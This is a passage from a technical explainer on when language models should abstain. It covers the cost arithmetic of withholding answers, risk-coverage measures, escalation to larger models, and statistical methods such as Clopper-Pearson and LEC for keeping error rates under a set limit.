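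The formula needs calibrated scores because its threshold is a real probability of being right. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, so the threshold is 0.8, but answers that score 0.9 are right only 70% of the time. The system returns those answers and loses half a point on each, on average. An operator can fix this by recalibrating the scores on marked answers, or can ignore the formula, try every threshold on a calibration set and keep the one that earns the most points. The second method requires only that the scores rank the answers well.

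By the same arithmetic, a filter scores higher than returning no answers only if the share of right answers among those it returns is above *t*.

### What it costs to withhold a quarter of the answers

An early experiment with Llama 2, an open model from Meta that is now long out of date, shows the size of these costs. Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, asked it TriviaQA questions and withheld the answers with the highest semantic entropy. Without a filter, 84.4% of the answers were right. Accuracy rose to 86.0% when they withheld 5% of the answers and to 92.6% when they withheld 25%. For every 1,000 questions, that works out as follows:

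| Share withheld | Right answers returned | Wrong answers returned | Lost right answers | Wrong answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 844 | 156 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 817 | 133 | 27 | 23 |
| 25% | 694 | 56 | 150 | 100 |

Withholding 25% of the answers removes about 100 wrong ones and loses about 150 right ones, so it is worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong answer is worth more than about 1.5 right answers. Withholding 5% is worthwhile above about 1.2. Moving from 5% to 25% withholds another 200 answers, of which 123 were right, so that step is worthwhile only above about 1.6. If avoiding a wrong answer is worth 1.5 right ones, withholding 5% is therefore better than withholding none or 25%, even though withholding 25% gives much higher accuracy.

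These results are still far better than withholding answers at random, which would lose 5.4 right ones for every wrong one. Tomani and colleagues attribute their gains to "sacrificing only a few highly uncertain samples", but that describes only the smaller cut. The 8.2-point gain required withholding answers to a quarter of the questions, and most of those answers were right. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the scores hardly separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC between 0.43 and 0.60), so a filter there would do little better than random.

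With a better confidence score, a system can return more right answers without returning more wrong ones. Terven and colleagues compared two scores for answers from the open model Qwen3-14B. One was a self-check, which they calibrated on 500 marked answers. The other came from an add-on to the model, which they trained on 8,000 marked answers to predict whether an answer was right. They pooled the results from thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. On TriviaQA, the self-check returned 20.2% of the answers, with 23.0% of those wrong, while the trained scorer returned 30.9%, with 14.5% wrong. Per 1,000 questions, users would see about 156 right and 46 wrong answers with the self-check, and 264 right and 45 wrong with the trained scorer.

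On a second question set, NQ-Open, the trained scorer again beat the self-check, but its total was below zero, so at these penalties the operator would have done better to return no answers. Terven and colleagues had calibrated both scores on TriviaQA and did not adjust them for the new questions. Probabilities that hold for one set of questions may not hold for another, and the cost formula does not correct for that.

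### Comparing scores at every threshold

To show how the trade-off between wrong answers avoided and right answers lost changes with the threshold, researchers lower the threshold step by step and plot selective risk against coverage. On this risk-coverage curve for the ten answers in the earlier example, the risk starts at 0%, rises to 33% when the threshold admits the wrong answer with 0.90 confidence, falls to 17% at 60% coverage and ends at 40%, the error rate without a threshold.

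The area under this curve was 0.22, compared with 0.11 for a perfect ordering. Withholding answers in random order would give 0.40. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses random order as its baseline. Phillips and colleagues report the excess over the perfect ordering, which is also 0.11 here. This excludes the area that would remain even with a perfect score.

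The area also includes levels of coverage that an operator would never use. Error at fixed coverage is measured at a single level instead. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning, reports it at 80% and 90% coverage. At those levels, the ten answers have error rates of 25% and 33%. Coverage at fixed error is the share of answers the system can return without exceeding a chosen error rate. If the operator accepts at most 20% wrong answers, the system can return six of the ten.

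A score can be better on one of these measures and worse on another. Suppose a new score ranks the same ten answers differently, with four right answers at the top, followed by three wrong, two right and one wrong.

| Measure | Original scorer | New scorer | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.75 | Original |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve | 0.22 | 0.21 | New |
| Error at 80% coverage | 25% | 38% | Original |
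| Coverage at 10% error or less | 20% | 40% | New |
| Best total if an error costs 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | Original |
| Best total if an error costs 3 | 2 | 4 | New |

The new scorer's top four answers are all correct, so it suits an operator who wants to avoid errors, while the original suits one who wants to answer most questions. At a penalty of 1, the two scorers tie.

Estienne and colleagues found such a swap in practice when they scored one set of TriviaQA answers from the model Qwen3.5 9B in two ways. Word probability had the better AUROC (0.923, against 0.889 for a self-check), but the self-check had the better area under the risk-coverage curve (0.061, against 0.070, where lower is better).

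Accuracy among returned answers means little without coverage, the share of questions answered, because a system can raise its accuracy by answering fewer questions. This makes models trained to abstain hard to judge, since they usually have one fixed coverage and no threshold to adjust. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust the competing filter's threshold until its coverage matches the model's, then compare error rates.

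### Mistakes that change the winner

Comparing AUROC between different models is a frequent mistake. Estienne and colleagues point out that each model gives different answers, so each AUROC is calculated on a different set of right and wrong ones, as if the models had been tested on different data. In their results, with word probability as the score, Qwen3.5 9B had an AUROC of 0.923 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.855. But Qwen got 25.1% of the questions wrong and Gemini 6.4%, and Gemini's area under the risk-coverage curve was much smaller (0.015 against 0.070). A user would be better off with Gemini at most levels of coverage, despite its lower AUROC.

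The area is also limited, because it depends only on the order of the scores and not on their values. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stated confidence and word probability had almost equal areas, 0.024 and 0.025, although stated confidence was less well calibrated. Estienne and colleagues propose a measure that also penalizes misleading values. In the version they recommend for high-stakes uses, the penalty at confidence *q* is 1 − *q* for a right answer and 1 − *q* − log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, the penalties are 0.10 and 2.40. At 0.99, they are 0.01 and 4.62. By this measure, stated confidence was clearly worse for Flash Lite (0.462 against 0.272). This difference matters to an operator who takes the threshold from the cost formula, but not to one who sets it by trial on marked answers.

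Marking answers wrongly may do more damage than choosing a poor measure. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) surveyed how researchers test confidence scores and found AUROC in 40 papers, 59.7% of the total. Some of the papers used a language model to judge answers, and others used word overlap with the reference answer, with cutoffs from 0.3 to 0.7. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field lacks any outside check on its scores, shows that moving such a cutoff can change how the tested methods rank.

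Estienne and colleagues marked answers to 455 TriviaQA questions by hand and compared the results with automatic marks from text matching and a Gemini model. For Ministral 3 8B, the error rate was 36.9% with automatic marks and 23.7% with human marks. With automatic marks, word probability had a slightly smaller area under the risk-coverage curve than the self-check (0.145 against 0.160, where lower is better). With human marks, the self-check did much better (0.073 against 0.227). The swap for Qwen3.5 9B also appears only with human marks; with automatic marks, word probability does better on both measures. A difference of a few hundredths between two scores is therefore weak evidence that one is better, unless someone has checked the marking.

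### Passing the question to a person or a stronger model

A withheld answer earns nothing only if nobody else takes the question. Suppose a person or a stronger model takes it over, and the result is worth *r* points on average after paying for the extra work. Returning the first answer then pays only when

$$p > \frac{c+r}{1+c}.$$

If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, the threshold is 0.75 when there is no fallback. A fallback worth half a point raises the threshold to 0.875, so it makes sense to withhold more answers.

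This formula assumes that the fallback is equally useful for every question, but a question that defeats a small model often defeats a large one too. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, works out how much this matters. Let *a*₁ be the accuracy of the first model and *A*₁ the AUROC of the confidence score for its answers. Let *a*₂ be the accuracy of the second model and *A*₂ the AUROC of the same score for the second model's answers. Compared with passing on the same number of questions at random, using the score raises accuracy by

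$$a_1(1-a_1)\left(A_1-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) - a_2(1-a_2)\left(A_2-\tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

averaged over every possible share of questions passed on. Take a small model that is right 60% of the time, a large one that is right 80% of the time, and a score with an AUROC of 0.8 for the small model. If the score has no bearing on whether the large model succeeds (*A*₂ = 0.5), the gain is 7.2 percentage points. If it partly reflects how hard the question is for any model (*A*₂ = 0.7), the gain drops to 4.0 points, although the score is just as good at spotting the small model's errors.

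Bouchard tested this kind of escalation with eight models, five question sets and nine scores. Two models in sequence beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points. Simulated scores with an AUROC of 0.9 made a third model worthwhile on four of the five sets, but only if they reflected just the current model's errors. The benefit disappeared when simulated scores with the same AUROC also reflected difficulty shared across models.

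The savings can be large when a small model handles most cases well. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) used stated confidence to decide which scoring decisions in educational assessments to send to a larger model. Compared with always using the larger model, this cut costs by 76% for Claude models, 49% for GPT and 81% for Gemini, and cut the typical waiting time by 61% to 82%. The study picked its thresholds on the same data it used to measure the results, so the trade-off may be less favorable on new data.

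Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, describe mistakes they nearly published. They used semantic entropy from ten samples to decide when a small model should hand a question to a large one. On synthetic arithmetic problems, it detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. A formula that multiplies the number of digits by the number of operations in the question, without calling a model, scored 0.839 and 0.830, so the ten samples gave no clear advantage over a calculation from the question alone.

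On GSM8K the same signal passed this test, with a score of 0.871 compared with 0.649 for a difficulty measure that counted the steps in the reference solution. The small model, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, got 37.2% of 250 problems right, and the 12-billion version got 48.4%. When the system sent 56% of the problems to the larger model, it got 52.8% right, about nine points more than when it sent the same number at random. This was also better than using the larger model alone, because the system kept some of the small model's right answers on problems the larger model got wrong.

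But the small model has to produce all its samples before the system can decide whether to pass a question on. If a small-model answer costs one unit and a large-model answer costs twelve, ten samples plus the escalated questions cost 16.7 units per question, 39% more than always calling the large model. With *k* samples and a share *s* of questions passed on, escalation saves money only if a large-model answer costs more than *k*/(1 − *s*) times as much as a small-model one, which is 23 times in this case. Five samples worked almost as well as ten. They got 52.0% right and lowered the cost to 11.6 units per question.

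Pishehvar and colleagues draw attention to several other traps:

- **The target.** Predicting that the small model is wrong is easier than predicting that the large one will put it right. On GSM8K, the AUROCs were 0.871 and 0.734.
- **The room for improvement.** On the synthetic problems, even a perfect choice between the models would have beaten the large model by only 2.1 points. In a preliminary check on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, both models failed on 72% of the questions, and no router can fix that.
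- **The sample size.** Word probability had an AUROC of 0.857 in a pilot with 15 questions and about 0.43 with 96. Merely drawing new samples for the same questions shifted the AUROC of semantic entropy by 0.04.
- **The default threshold.** A cheaper signal, which looked up similar past questions, made the right decision 73% of the time at a threshold of 0.5. Never passing anything on would have been right 80% of the time.

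### Giving a less specific answer

A long answer contains many claims, and withholding all of it because of one doubtful date wastes the rest. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) propose selective abstraction, which makes doubtful claims vaguer where possible instead of removing them. The model writes its answer, splits it into single claims and states its confidence in each. For every claim below the threshold, it writes increasingly vague versions and rates its confidence in those too. The system keeps the most specific version that passes, or drops the claim if none does. The model then combines the remaining claims into running text.

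Suppose a model writes in a biography that someone was born in London. Its confidence is 0.70 in that claim and 0.95 in "born in England". If a correct claim earns 1 point and an error loses 3, the London claim scores −0.2 on average, so an ordinary filter would delete it. Replacing it with the England claim would score about 0.5 on average (0.7 × 0.95 − 3 × 0.05), even if the vaguer claim earns only 0.7 points when right.

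The figure of 0.7 comes from the way Goren and colleagues measure information, which is by how far a claim narrows down the possibilities:

$$I = 1 - \frac{\log(\text{number of entities that fit the claim})}{\log(\text{number of entities of that type})}$$

The database Wikidata listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. The claim that someone was born in London therefore carries 0.39 units of information, and the vaguer claim that they were born in England carries 0.28, or about 70% as much. Coverage here means the share of the original information that is kept, and selective risk means the share of the remaining claims for which a fact-checking program finds no support in Wikipedia.

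Goren and colleagues tested five models on biographies and on questions from 38 subject areas. Compared with deleting doubtful claims, selective abstraction reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve by an average of 20.68% on the biographies and 13.24% on the other questions. The largest reduction was 35.61%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies, where the area fell from 0.116 to 0.075. These reductions are relative, and the drops in percentage points are much smaller. A simpler method, which asked the model to rewrite each doubtful claim without restricting how, performed much closer to selective abstraction. Selective abstraction improved on it by an average of 7.13% on the biographies and 8.28% on the other questions, but did very slightly worse for one model on the biographies. Much of the benefit seems to come from making claims vaguer by any method, and less from the ordered list of versions.

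The method still depends on the confidence score, so a false claim with a high score keeps all its detail. Splitting, rating and rebuilding the answer also takes extra computation. The measure of information doesn't account for which details matter to the reader. A genealogist who needs a parish learns nothing useful from "born in England", even though the formula scores most of the information as kept. Human and AI judges generally preferred the vaguer answers to the originals, but how strongly depended on the model that wrote them.

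### Stopping partway through

Scoring an answer only after it is finished saves none of the computation used to write it, which matters for models that reason at length. Scoring the question alone avoids that computation but misses mistakes made along the way. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use a small probe that reads the model's activations at every token and estimates the probability that the final answer will be right. They count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so the value of abstaining serves as the probability threshold. Generation stops as soon as the estimate falls below it.

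Davidov and colleagues prove that, with perfect estimates, this rule never does worse than letting the model finish every answer or deciding from the question alone. It can do worse than a check at a fixed later point, because a line of reasoning that looks hopeless sometimes recovers.

In practice the estimates beat every alternative tested. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, Phi-3-mini got 16% right without abstaining. When the system abstained on 90% of the problems, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the best alternative. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative. At 90% abstention, stopping midway saved 92% to 95% as many tokens as deciding before the model had written anything. At 10% abstention, it saved 63% to 86% as many.

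High accuracy at 90% abstention is not always useful. On GSM8K, the Qwen model got 88% right without any filter, 92% at 10% abstention and 99% at 90%. Going from 10% to 90% removes about 71 more wrong answers per 1,000 questions but loses about 729 more right ones. That is worthwhile only if avoiding one wrong answer matters more than keeping ten right ones. The loss comes from the abstention rate, since even a confidence score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would lose 780 of the 880 right answers at 90% abstention.

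The alternatives in the main comparison all decided either before the model began answering or at one fixed point early in the answer. None scored the finished answer, so the results don't show how much accuracy, if any, an operator loses by stopping early.

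## Choosing a threshold that keeps errors under a set limit

Sometimes an operator has not put a number on the harm of a wrong answer but has set a limit on errors, for example that at most 5% of the returned answers may be wrong. To find a threshold that meets this limit, the operator needs a calibration set of questions with known answers, kept aside for this purpose. The simplest method is to run the system on these questions and choose the lowest threshold at which the observed error rate is within the limit.

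For the ten answers in the earlier example and a limit of 20%, this gives a threshold of 0.70, which returns six answers, one of them wrong. But six answers are very weak evidence. Even if 40% of all answers scoring 0.70 or more were wrong in the long run, a sample of six would contain at most one error 23% of the time. A larger sample reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. If the true error rate at some threshold is 12%, a sample of 100 returned answers will contain ten or fewer errors about a third of the time, making the threshold appear to meet a 10% limit.

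Trying many thresholds raises the risk of choosing one that exceeds the error limit. Every threshold that is slightly too loose has some chance of passing by luck, and the method keeps the loosest one that passes. If 20 unsafe thresholds each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time. In practice, the thresholds share most of their answers and so tend to pass or fail together, which makes the chance lower than 64%, but it can still be well above 5%.

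### Replacing the observed error rate with an upper bound

Two similar methods deal with the noise by asking how high the true error rate could plausibly be. One comes from Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, and the other, called CIC, from Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. Both work in three steps:

1. At a candidate threshold, count the calibration answers that the system would return (*m*) and the wrong ones among them (*w*).
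2. Find the error rate *R* at which a sample of *m* answers would contain *w* errors or fewer with a probability of only δ, usually 5%. This is the Clopper-Pearson upper bound, which dates from 1934:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{w} \binom{m}{i} R^i (1-R)^{m-i} = \delta$$

3. Keep the loosest threshold whose bound is within the limit.

For six answers with one error, the bound is 58%, so the threshold of 0.70 fails. No threshold could pass with only ten answers, because meeting a 20% limit requires at least 14 returned answers, even if all of them are right.

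With no errors, the sum reduces to (1 − *R*)^*m* = δ. For a single threshold fixed in advance, the number of returned answers needed to support a limit of α is therefore

$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

At 95% confidence this comes to 59 answers for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. Every error in the sample raises the number:

| Errors among returned answers | Answers needed for a 5% limit | Answers needed for a 1% limit |
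|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |

These are returned answers, so a system that returns a quarter of its answers needs about four times as many marked questions.

Both papers also try a simpler bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a fixed allowance to the observed error rate:

$$\frac{w}{m} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

This method is quicker to compute but requires far more answers than necessary when the limit is strict. Even with no errors, it requires 600 returned answers to support a 5% limit and 14,979 to support a 1% limit.

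For a single fixed threshold, the bound is guaranteed to be at least as high as the true error rate for at least 95% of the calibration sets an operator might draw. This guarantee applies to the long-run error rate, so an individual batch of new answers can still exceed the limit. If the limit is 10% and the true rate is 9%, about 29% of batches of 100 returned answers contain more than ten errors.

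### Testing many thresholds

A 5% risk of being misled at each threshold can add up to much more over a whole search. In their proof, Dong and Shinnou deal with this by fixing a list of *K* thresholds in advance and testing each one at δ/*K* instead of δ, a Bonferroni correction. The chance that any of the *K* bounds is too low is then at most δ. With 20 thresholds, the number of error-free answers needed only about doubles, from 59 to 117 for a 5% limit and from 299 to 597 for a 1% limit.

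COIN avoids the correction by testing the thresholds in a fixed order. It starts with the strictest and keeps a threshold only if every stricter one has also passed. It can therefore choose an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one it tests passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. Taken literally, this rule never returns any answers at ordinary error limits. The strictest threshold returns one calibration answer, and even if that answer is right, the upper bound on the threshold's error rate is 95%. A usable version has to start from a threshold that is fixed in advance and returns enough answers to pass. In describing their implementation, Wang and colleagues instead take the loosest threshold whose bound passes, reasoning that the error rate nearly always rises as the threshold loosens.

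Dong and Shinnou drop the correction in their experiments and cite the fixed-order argument instead. But their algorithm checks every observed score and keeps the last one that passes, even if earlier ones failed. Neither their proof nor the fixed-order argument covers that procedure.

Salem and colleagues ran a similar uncorrected search over 100 thresholds, using 500 random splits of a set of school science questions into calibration and test halves. The error rate in the test half exceeded the 10% limit in 9% to 11% of trials, although the method was meant to fail in at most 5%. They attribute this to the small calibration set of about 586 questions, but a small set should make the bound more cautious, not less reliable.

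A more likely explanation is noise in the test half. The bound keeps the error rate observed on the calibration half about 1.6 standard errors below the limit. The difference between the error rates of two equally noisy halves varies about 1.4 times as much as either rate, so the test half would exceed the limit about 12% of the time even if the bound were valid. The 9% to 11% therefore doesn't show whether the uncorrected search broke the guarantee.

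Dong and Shinnou's results follow the same pattern of average errors a little below the limit. They scored answers by semantic entropy from ten samples, used half of each question set for calibration, and repeated the split 100 times. These are the results for three models on TriviaQA with the Clopper-Pearson bound:

| Model | Error without a filter | Error and coverage at a 5% limit | Error and coverage at a 10% limit |
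|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 3.8%, 24% | 8.6%, 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 4.2%, 72% | 9.0%, 94% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 4.0%, 62% | 8.8%, 100% |

For Qwen2.5-3B, the search found no acceptable threshold at the 5% limit in 34 of the 100 splits, and the figures in the table cover the other 66. With Hoeffding's bound, the search failed in all 100 splits for six of the seven models tested, as expected from the figure of 600 error-free answers.

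In the COIN experiments, the filter kept 85% of Qwen2.5-14B's right answers on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, when the error limit was 15%. That was 36 percentage points more than conformal alignment, an earlier method that compares each new answer with the whole calibration set. In some of the experiments, Hoeffding's bound appeared to keep more right answers than Clopper-Pearson. This is probably because Wang and colleagues scored a trial as zero whenever the test error exceeded the limit, which penalizes a method whose error rate is close to the limit.

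### Limiting the error on average

A bound that must hold for 95% of calibration sets leaves a gap between the limit and the typical error rate, and this gap costs right answers. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, try to close it by limiting the expected error instead. With a limit of α, each wrong answer above the threshold adds 1 − α to a running total, and each right one subtracts α. LEC picks the loosest threshold at which the total is −1 or less:

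$$w - \alpha m \le -1, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{w+1}{m} \le \alpha$$

LEC uses the simplest method but adds one imaginary error to the count. For 500 returned answers and a 10% limit, LEC accepts up to 49 errors, while an uncorrected Clopper-Pearson bound accepts up to 38.

LEC's guarantee is also weaker than COIN's. Even if LEC worked as claimed, it would only limit the share of wrong answers pooled across many operators who each drew their own calibration set, chose a threshold and answered new questions. That share would be at most α, but many of the operators could still have thresholds with error rates above α. COIN's guarantee applies to the threshold an operator actually gets, so it is more useful to someone who calibrates once and then deploys.

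LEC kept more right answers than COIN. For Llama-3.2-3B on CommonsenseQA, LEC kept 19.6% of right answers at a 5% error limit, compared with 11.9% for COIN, and 41.1% at a 10% limit, compared with 37.4%. Wang and colleagues also use LEC to set thresholds for two models together, with a single limit on their combined errors. At a 15% limit, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B together returned about 3,452 right answers, compared with 3,338 for Qwen alone and 3,080 for Llama alone.

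But the guarantee can fail even on average. Several of the same researchers later showed this in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), where they found an error in LEC's proof. The proof treats a new question as interchangeable with the calibration questions after the threshold has been chosen, but it no longer is, because the choice depended on which calibration answers were right.

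Their counterexample uses 25 calibration questions and a 20% limit. When all answers are ranked by confidence, the top tenth are right, the next tenth wrong, the next four-tenths right and the last four-tenths wrong. Wang and colleagues calculated the result exactly by going through all 3,276 ways 25 questions can fall into these four bands, and found that 20.8% of the answers LEC returns are wrong. The excess is small and the example is artificial, but it disproves the theorem.

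They also ran LEC on real questions, with four models, three question sets and five limits. The pooled error exceeded the limit in 21 of the 60 combinations, and in four of those it did so by clearly more than the variation between splits. The worst case was Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA with a 5% limit, where LEC returned 2.6% of the answers and 7.3% of those were wrong. Many of the other combinations were easy because the model's error rate was within the limit without a filter.

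### The stability-compensated method

To repair LEC, Wang and colleagues first use a separate set of marked questions to certify an anchor, a fairly strict threshold that keeps the error rate safely within the limit. The anchor's margin η is its coverage multiplied by the gap between the limit and its error rate. For example, if the limit is 20% and the anchor returns half the answers, with 4% of those returned being wrong, the margin is 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.04) = 0.08.

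A second set of *n* marked questions can then loosen the threshold, but only past a fixed number *h* of further calibration answers. In the better of two versions, *h* is the largest whole number for which the margin would cover the cost even if every extra answer were wrong:

$$(1-\alpha)\,h \le (n+1)\,\eta\,(1-q)$$

Here *q* is an upper limit on the chance that the anchor itself looks unsafe in the second set, and is usually tiny. In one run on CommonsenseQA, the certified margin was 0.0806 and *n* was 2,738, so the threshold could move past 275 more answers, about a tenth of the set. Within that range, the method chooses the loosest threshold at which the observed error does not exceed the limit.

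The guarantee is that the error rate, averaged over draws of the second set and of new questions, is within the limit. It holds with 95% probability over the draw of the questions that certify the anchor. As with LEC, this doesn't guarantee that the error rate is within the limit at the particular threshold an operator ends up with.

Wang and colleagues compared the method with LEC and with a Clopper-Pearson search over 20 thresholds that includes the Bonferroni correction, as in Dong and Shinnou's proof. The table gives coverage and error for Qwen2.5-32B, averaged over 100 splits:

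| Question set | Limit | LEC | Stability-compensated | Corrected Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 5% | 66%, 5.0% | 40%, 1.6% | 59%, 3.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 10% | 85%, 9.9% | 58%, 3.6% | 79%, 8.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 100%, 16.0% | 78%, 7.8% | 100%, 16.0% |
| TriviaQA | 5% | 8%, 6.3% | Nothing returned | Nothing returned |
| TriviaQA | 10% | 39%, 10.2% | Nothing returned | 29%, 7.6% |
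| TriviaQA | 20% | 64%, 20.2% | 39%, 10.4% | 58%, 16.9% |

The new method is far more cautious than it needs to be. On CommonsenseQA with a 20% limit, it withheld 22% of the answers although only 16% of all answers were wrong. The corrected Clopper-Pearson search returned more answers in 51 of the 60 combinations, fewer in six, and tied in three where both returned nothing. These counts were the same when the search used only the second set of marked questions, less than half of the data that the new method needed. The search's guarantee also applies to the threshold actually chosen. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments show no practical advantage for the new method over the search. On this evidence, the older search is the better choice for an operator who wants to set one threshold and keep it.

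### Errors concentrated in one group

All these methods limit the error rate over all returned answers. The rate can be much higher for one kind of question, and if that kind becomes more common, the overall rate rises. Salem and colleagues calibrated a single threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, then tested it on a set in which half were hard. The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B.

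The researchers first defined a question as hard if the model had low confidence in its answer. This made the test partly circular, because the threshold uses the same score. When they defined difficulty by a different model's score, the figures were 31%, 36% and 39%. Using a separate threshold for each of the three difficulty groups reduced them to 2%, 2% and 7%.

Salem and colleagues' full method sets a threshold for each group and one for the whole set, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of thresholds. A new answer must first reach the threshold for its own group. If it fails, the system tries the whole-set threshold, which they calibrate only on questions that the group thresholds left unanswered. With the unshifted mixture, the error rate never exceeded the limit in 500 trials for Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B, but coverage fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen and from 70% to 48% for Llama.

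Most of the improvement came from returning fewer answers. When Salem and colleagues tightened a single threshold until its coverage matched the group method's, it protected the groups about equally well. For Qwen, the worst-off group exceeded the error limit in 1% of trials with either method. With the original, looser single threshold, the worst-off group exceeded it in 70% to 96% of trials across the models and mixtures tested. The group method has one practical advantage because it finds a safe coverage level by itself, while Salem and colleagues had to take the matched threshold's coverage level from the group method's results.

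Small groups are hard to certify. If the 5% risk is split across five thresholds, each group needs at least 44 correct answers, with no errors, to support a 10% error limit. A scheme with dozens of subjects and three levels of difficulty would need thousands of marked questions, and many more if the model makes mistakes.

### Questions unlike the calibration set

The guarantees assume that new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions, and that the model, prompt and scorer stay the same. People who choose their inputs to get past a filter break these assumptions deliberately, but ordinary changes can break them too. When Salem and colleagues switched Qwen3-4B to a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning and kept the old threshold, 20.3% of the returned answers were wrong, twice the limit. Wording the original prompt more formally barely changed the error rate (7.8%,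 compared with 7.3%). Recalibrating on the reasoning prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%.

Harder questions have a similar effect. For Qwen3-4B, a threshold calibrated on easy questions gave an error rate of 23.3% on hard ones, with difficulty again defined by another model's score. Calibrating on harder questions is safer but can withhold most answers. Salem and colleagues took a threshold from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with ten options each, and applied it to the science questions. Llama-3.1-8B returned only 29% of its answers, and the other two models returned none.

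Enough marked questions from the new source solve the problem. With 25, Llama still returned no answers, because a 10% error limit requires at least 29 error-free answers. Coverage rose to 28% with 50 questions, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500.

### Wrong marks in the calibration set

A guarantee about errors depends on the calibration answers being marked correctly as right or wrong. Salem and colleagues flipped some of these marks at random and found that the filter became stricter. Coverage for Qwen3-4B fell from 85% to 83% with 1% of the marks flipped, to 57% with 5% and to 8.5% with 10%. This happens because most of the model's answers are right, so random flips mark more right answers as wrong than the reverse.

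Lenient marking is more dangerous, and this experiment doesn't test it. If a marker accepts half of all wrong answers as correct, a system with a measured error rate of 10% has a true error rate of 20%, and adding more calibration data won't reveal the difference.

The way answers are marked can greatly change the measured error rate. Dong and Shinnou counted a TriviaQA answer as right if its similarity to the reference was at least 0.6, and found that Qwen2.5-7B got 12.5% of the questions wrong. Wang and colleagues required an exact match with one of the accepted answers after tidying the punctuation, and the same model got 54.7% wrong. The prompts and the samples of questions also differed, so marking may not explain the whole gap. Exact matching is known to reject some right answers, so the true error rate is probably between the two. Under a 15% error limit, a system could return every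 answer with the first marking method but would have to withhold most of them with the second.

### Limits that leave almost nothing to return

Some error limits can't be met with a given model and confidence score. At a 5% limit on TriviaQA, the corrected Clopper-Pearson search returned no answers for three of the four models that Wang and colleagues tested, and 0.4% of the answers for the fourth. On CommonsenseQA, it returned 32% to 59% of the answers. The scores ranked answers about equally well on both sets, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.84 on TriviaQA and 0.80 to 0.85 on CommonsenseQA. But the models got 39% to 55% of the TriviaQA questions wrong, compared with 16% to 22% on CommonsenseQA. When a model makes more errors, more of them receive high scores, even if the AUROC is the same.

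More marked questions help only if some threshold actually meets the limit. For Qwen2.5-32B on TriviaQA with a 10% limit, increasing the number of marked questions from 2,490 to 5,976 raised coverage from 19% to 29%. With a 5% limit, coverage was zero in both cases.

Repeating a failed search until it returns a threshold is unreliable, because the guarantee allows a 5% chance of choosing an unsafe threshold and counts every search that returns nothing as a success. If nearly all searches return nothing, the few that return a threshold may do so mainly by luck. In Dong and Shinnou's experiments with Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, 86 of 100 searches found no threshold that met a 5% error limit. The thresholds from the other 14 let through about 4% of the answers, with an average error rate of 5.5%.

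## Models that decide for themselves when to decline

An operator can let the model decide when to decline, instead of using an outside filter that applies a separate rule to each answer. The operator either states the threshold in the prompt or trains the model to decline when it is likely to be wrong. This needs no scorer, and the model can give a vaguer answer or ask for details instead of giving nothing. But the operator loses some control, because a model told to be stricter may ignore the instruction or even answer more, whereas raising an outside filter's threshold can never increase the number of answers it returns.

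### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace wrong answers to both main stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Any such model can double as a test of whether a statement is valid, by accepting the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when it writes is tied to the error rate of this test:

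$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and wrong statements, and δ is a measure of poor calibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the middle term has little effect. No pattern links people to their birthdays, so the test does badly on birthdays that are rare in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

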